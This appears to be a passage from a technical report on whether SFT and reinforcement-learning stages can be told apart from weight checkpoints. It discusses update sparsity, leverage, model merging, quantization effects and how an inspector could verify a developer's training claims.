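Engineers have measured update sparsity on large models because it affects how quickly new weights can be sent between machines. In large reinforcement-learning systems, one group of machines (the trainer) updates the weights while another generates answers. The second group needs fresh copies of the weights, and sending the whole model after every update is slow. If an update changes few stored values, the trainer can send only those.

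Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, counted the bf16 values that stayed the same from one update to the next on four models.

| Model | Weights | Unchanged between consecutive updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8B | at least 98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 30B | 99.3 to 99.4%, averaged over each run |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 106B | about 98 to 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | at least 99.5% after the first few updates |

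The largest model had the sparsest updates, but the 106B model's updates were denser than the 30B model's, so sparsity doesn't simply rise with size. The range for the 30B model covers five kinds of reinforcement learning. Training it as an agent left 99.30% of the weights unchanged and ordinary GRPO left 99.39%, so an analyst again has little hope of telling the two apart.

Companies that run such systems report similar figures. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* states that more than 98% of bf16 weights stay the same between consecutive checkpoints. In its example, the trainer sends an average of 20.3 GiB instead of a full 1,024 GiB checkpoint, though the size of a compressed file doesn't directly measure how many weights changed. Fireworks AI sells this service, but it says it used the same design to train Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor. Hugging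 Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) cites Cursor's report that the trainer uploaded compressed weight differences at every training step.

These counts are per step, so they can't be compared directly with R1-Zero's 86.0%, which covers a whole stage. If each step changed a random 0.5% of the weights, 86% would remain unchanged after about 30 steps, but R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps. Its training must have repeatedly changed the same weights or reversed earlier changes, unless the tolerance or the file format hid many of the changes.

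Smaller runs show both effects. By the tenth step of a GRPO run on the 30B model, the median share of changed positions that had changed before reached about 72%. In the PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and then returned to their old values, and 20% ended up different.

Hu and colleagues also provide evidence against one possible reason for the sparse update in the Qwen section's 30B mixture-of-experts pair, which is that many experts (groups of weights that the model uses for only some tokens) were idle. In ten consecutive steps on a model of the same design, 97.98% of the expert matrices changed at every step and only 0.46% never changed. Individual weights within the experts may still have received smaller updates.

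None of these reports include measurements of SFT. By Miahi and Belilovsky's rounding threshold, one step at the peak learning rate of Tülu 3's 8B SFT stage would probably also leave most stored values unchanged. The engineering reports confirm that reinforcement learning gives sparse updates on very large models, but they don't show that a single SFT step would look any different.

### Leverage on a larger model

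An update's leverage is its effect on predictions relative to that of random noise of the same size. Leverage changes with model size even when the recipe and displacement stay the same. Shiromani repeated the controlled SFT and DPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B. At equal displacement, SFT had 4 to 6 times as much leverage as on the 0.5B model, and DPO had 1.1 to 2.7 times as much.

Suppose that on the 0.5B model SFT has a leverage of 50 and DPO has 150, since DPO's leverage is typically three times SFT's at a displacement of 0.001. A threshold of 100 separates them. On the 7B model, the same runs would have leverages of 200 to 300 for SFT and 165 to 405 for DPO. Both would be above 100, and no new threshold would be sure to separate them, because the ranges overlap.

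Each 7B curve comes from a single run. Repeated runs elsewhere in the paper varied by up to 48% of their mean, so the smallest DPO shift could be due to chance. The SFT shift is too large to be explained by chance.

The contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning may also narrow as models grow. On the 0.5B model, at a displacement of about 0.0013, GRPO had 4 to 7 times the leverage of SFT. Shiromani didn't run GRPO at 7B. In the nearest comparison, the released reinforcement-learning updates of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of the SFT run on Qwen2.5-7B. The models and data differ, so this is only a hint that the contrast narrows. V3-Base is nearly a hundred times the size of the 7B model, and nobody has measured whether the narrowing continues up to that size.

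Test scores can shift even more with model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 instruct models on the GSM8K word problems with several methods, including SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO. With adapters at both sizes, SFT raised the score by 7.4 points at 3B and 0.6 at 7B, while SimPO lowered it by 3.8 points at 3B and raised it by 10.0 at 7B. An analyst who inferred from the 3B models that SimPO hurts arithmetic would be wrong at 7B. Part of the reversal is due to answer format rather than ability, since the 3B starting model scored 10.7% under the strict format and 62.9% under a more lenient one.

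### Missing anchors

Displacement, the share of unchanged weights, and leverage all require the exact anchor. Some developers of large models publish their bases, including the GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V3.1 bases that Hu and colleagues used, but a public base can be the wrong anchor for a later release.

According to Microsoft's model catalogue, the Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5, a 2026 open-weight model, by continuing to pretrain Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The difference between Kimi-K2-Base and K2.5 therefore reflects this additional pretraining as well as all the post-training.

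Long stretches of OLMo 3's pretraining moved the weights by about 0.37 of their length. If the extra pretraining did the same and reinforcement learning moved the weights by 0.001 of their length, reinforcement learning would contribute less than a hundred-thousandth of the update's squared length. Almost every weight would have changed, and leverage would mostly describe the pretraining. An analyst would need the checkpoint saved after those 15 trillion tokens.

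Without it, the analyst would be left with the finished weights and with output tests that barely beat chance under realistic conditions.

### Many teachers and one student

Tülu 3 runs each method once, in a fixed order. Several large models of 2026 were post-trained in a less linear way. Lambert describes one such recipe, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer starts with general SFT, then trains a separate specialist for each area, such as code or mathematics, with more SFT and a lot of reinforcement learning. A single student then learns from all the specialists by distillation on its own answers, as the smaller Qwen3 models did from their teachers.

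Kimi K3 was distilled from nine such teachers, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten each. Nemotron went through two rounds of this distillation. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation. Lambert notes that laboratories are far from agreeing on a method, so a classifier built for one pipeline may not work on another.

This makes the label unclear. If the student starts from the general SFT checkpoint, its weights may never have gone through reinforcement learning, although its skills come from teacher models that did. A developer that had promised "no reinforcement learning" could then truthfully say that the released model was never trained on a reward. An inspector who cared about what the training produced would want to examine the teachers, which the developer may never release.

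The distillation stage probably affects every measure, and none of the labelled pairs in the earlier sections isolates its effect. If Mukherjee and colleagues are right about the cause of sparse updates, distillation on the student's own answers should leave many weights unchanged, as reinforcement learning does. Output tests could also mislead, since one test for reinforcement learning has already given a positive result for an SFT student of a teacher trained with reinforcement learning.

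### Merging

Developers can also combine several trained versions of a model by adding or averaging their updates. One published technique, DARE, keeps each weight's change with probability p and multiplies the surviving changes by 1/p to compensate. Shiromani derived how much this should alter a model's predictions, relative to the effect of the update itself:

relative damage ≈ (1 − p) / (p · s)

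Here s is the update's leverage relative to that of an update with the same magnitudes but random signs. For the step from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruct version, s is 18.4. Keeping half of the changes should therefore cause damage of 0.5/(0.5 × 18.4), or 5.4%, and Shiromani measured 4.8%.

That small loss would change the result of a sparsity test. About 14% of the weights in this pair were unchanged. Dropping half of the changes at random would raise that share to about 57%, above the 25% cutoff from the previous section. The test would then label a mostly SFT-like update as reinforcement learning.

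Leverage would shift too, falling roughly in proportion to p, because multiplying the surviving changes by 1/p makes the update longer while barely altering its effect. An analyst would have to know about the merge before using either measure. Averaging complete models raises a related problem, because the result no longer has a single anchor or a single last stage.

### Much longer reinforcement learning

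According to Lambert, developers have been rapidly increasing post-training compute, especially for reinforcement learning. A run is therefore more likely to fall below a sparsity threshold set using short runs.

Displacement may remain informative for longer, since even the ProRL model had moved only about an eighth as far as Tülu 3 did during SFT. To move that far, ProRL would need about 8 times as many steps if displacement grows in proportion to the number of steps, or roughly 65 times as many if it grows with the square root, as in a random walk. A higher learning rate would reduce the number of steps needed.

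The longest post-training run with evidence on leverage is the RLVR run of OLMo 2 1B, where leverage stayed roughly level. Results from pretraining suggest that it might still fall over longer runs. Shiromani found that 814-step stretches late in OLMo 3's main pretraining had leverages of 4 to 15 on ordinary prose, but stretches of 30,000 steps or more had a leverage of about 1, no more than random noise.

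The explanation is that each batch of data pushes the weights in a slightly random direction. Late in training, the weights stop moving far along the directions that matter most to the predictions, because training keeps correcting them. Random movements keep accumulating in the many directions that hardly matter, so the total update looks more and more like noise. Reinforcement learning also trains on random samples, so the update from a very long run might also come to look like noise, but none of the studies described so far measured leverage on such a run.

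### Coarser storage

Developers increasingly store or run large models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which round more coarsely than bf16. Bf16 has 8 significant bits, so an 8-bit format with 4 significant bits rounds 16 times more coarsely, and a 4-bit format with 2 rounds 64 times more coarsely.

The example is again a weight near 0.01 that starts exactly on a storable value. The table shows how many full-sized steps in one direction it takes to change the stored value at two learning rates, assuming the trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

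| Format | Gap near 0.01 | Steps at 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, 8 significant bits | 0.000061 | 31 | 7 |
| 8-bit, 4 significant bits | 0.00098 | 489 | 98 |
| 4-bit, 2 significant bits | 0.0039 | 1,954 | 391 |

A 300-step run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ could therefore change this weight's bf16 value but not its 8-bit value. The calculation is the same for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the weight would look unchanged in an 8-bit file after any of them.

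Measurements show the size of the effect. In one GRPO run on the 30B model, Hu and colleagues counted the weights that changed at each step in four formats. The shares were 99.46% in 32-bit, 2.43% in fp16, 0.61% in bf16 and 0.066% in 8-bit. The training was identical, and only the rounding differed. (The drop from bf16 to 8-bit is about ninefold rather than sixteenfold, perhaps because very small weights change in either format.)

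Displacement and leverage are distorted differently if the developer keeps precise weights and publishes 8-bit copies of both checkpoints. If many weights near 0.01, spread evenly between the values the 8-bit format can store, each moved by 0.00003, about 3% would cross a rounding boundary, and each of those would appear to move by 0.00098, about 33 times the true distance. The measured displacement would be nearly 6 times the true one. Most of the apparent update would be rounding noise with a leverage near 1, so a true leverage of 600 would be measured as about 20.

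This idealized arithmetic suggests that coarse storage makes an update look more like reinforcement learning when judged by its unchanged weights, and more like SFT when judged by its leverage. The effect on leverage is much smaller in bf16. When Shiromani rounded the repeated OLMo 2 DPO updates to bf16, leverage changed by only 3%.

Many 8-bit and 4-bit formats also store a shared scale for each block of weights. If the scale differs between two files, every weight in the block can appear to have changed, so an analyst should compare the scales separately.

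### Does the contrast still hold?

The case for transfer is that SFT and reinforcement learning have differed in the same way across several model families. SFT changed far more weights than reinforcement learning in pairs from the Qwen family, and the Llama-based Tülu 3 and both OLMo families showed a similar gap in displacement. *Sparse but Critical* found the difference at 32B parameters with equal data and step counts. Reinforcement learning also produces sparse updates in mixture-of-experts models and at 671B parameters. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that reinforcement learning needs low learning rates to stay stable. If so, the pattern should persist as long as that constraint does.

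However, the contrast could come from what the models trained on and how fast, with the method mattering only indirectly. SFT on a model's own best answers gave a sparse update, and frontier developers have good reasons to train this way, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. DPO on unfamiliar data gave a dense update. At 671B, the studies measured reinforcement learning but not SFT, so the two can't be compared at that scale. A developer who knows the test could also choose settings that weaken it.

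At every model size measured so far, a dense update is some evidence against an ordinary, fairly short reinforcement-learning run, provided the stage has a known anchor and both files are in bf16. But the error rate of a numerical threshold from a 7B model is unknown for a model a hundred times larger.

### What an inspector could calibrate on the spot

An inspector with access to a developer's intermediate checkpoints wouldn't have to carry thresholds over from small models. The inspector should first ask for the 32-bit weights from before and after the disputed stage. These would remove the storage problem, and the inspector could still round both sets to bf16 to compare them with published figures.

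The inspector could then train the previous section's controls on the developer's own machines to get thresholds for that model at its actual size. If the developer had saved checkpoints during the stage, the inspector could also compare whole leverage curves instead of single values.

Repeating the same training recipe would show how much the readings vary by chance. The rerun test needs 19 repeats to reach a p-value of 0.05, and repeating a complete stage that many times would take a great deal of compute. But 19 repeats of a 50-step segment come to 950 steps, less than an eighth of R1-Zero's run. These repeats would calibrate only that segment, so the inspector should choose it without telling the developer in advance.

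Looking at which weights changed would probably not help identify the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a DPO run and a PRIME run from the same anchor. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1% had also changed under PRIME, against 23.0% expected by chance. On another model, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed overlapped by about 60.5%, against 36.7% by chance. Different methods can evidently change many of the same weights, so a high overlap with a reinforcement-learning control wouldn't show that the stage was reinforcement learning.

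Records from the training system could be more informative than any of these measures. SFT and DPO train on fixed text, so the trainer doesn't need to keep sending new weights to the machines that generate answers. In the design Fireworks AI describes, the trainer regularly saves a full checkpoint to shared storage and saves compressed differences in between. A log of these saves would suggest that the model was trained on its own answers, though the method might be distillation rather than reinforcement learning. To tell which, the inspector would need to see whether the training code used rewards or a teacher's probabilities.

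An inspector could also check the log against the model by applying all the logged differences in order, starting from the anchor, and confirming that the result matches the deployed checkpoint. Hu and colleagues found that applying their differences reproduced the trainer's weights exactly over 500 steps. A dishonest developer could invent intermediate steps that end at the right weights, so the inspector would also have to recompute some steps from the recorded data. Chen and colleagues found that identical runs can diverge within a few steps, so the recomputed pieces would have to be very short, or the inspector would have to allow for small mismatches.

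None of this would reveal a training stage that the developer did not disclose. If the supplied anchor had already gone through reinforcement learning, every control trained from it would inherit that training, and the calibration would look normal. To find the missing stage, the inspector would have to trace the checkpoints, and those of any teacher models, back to pretraining.
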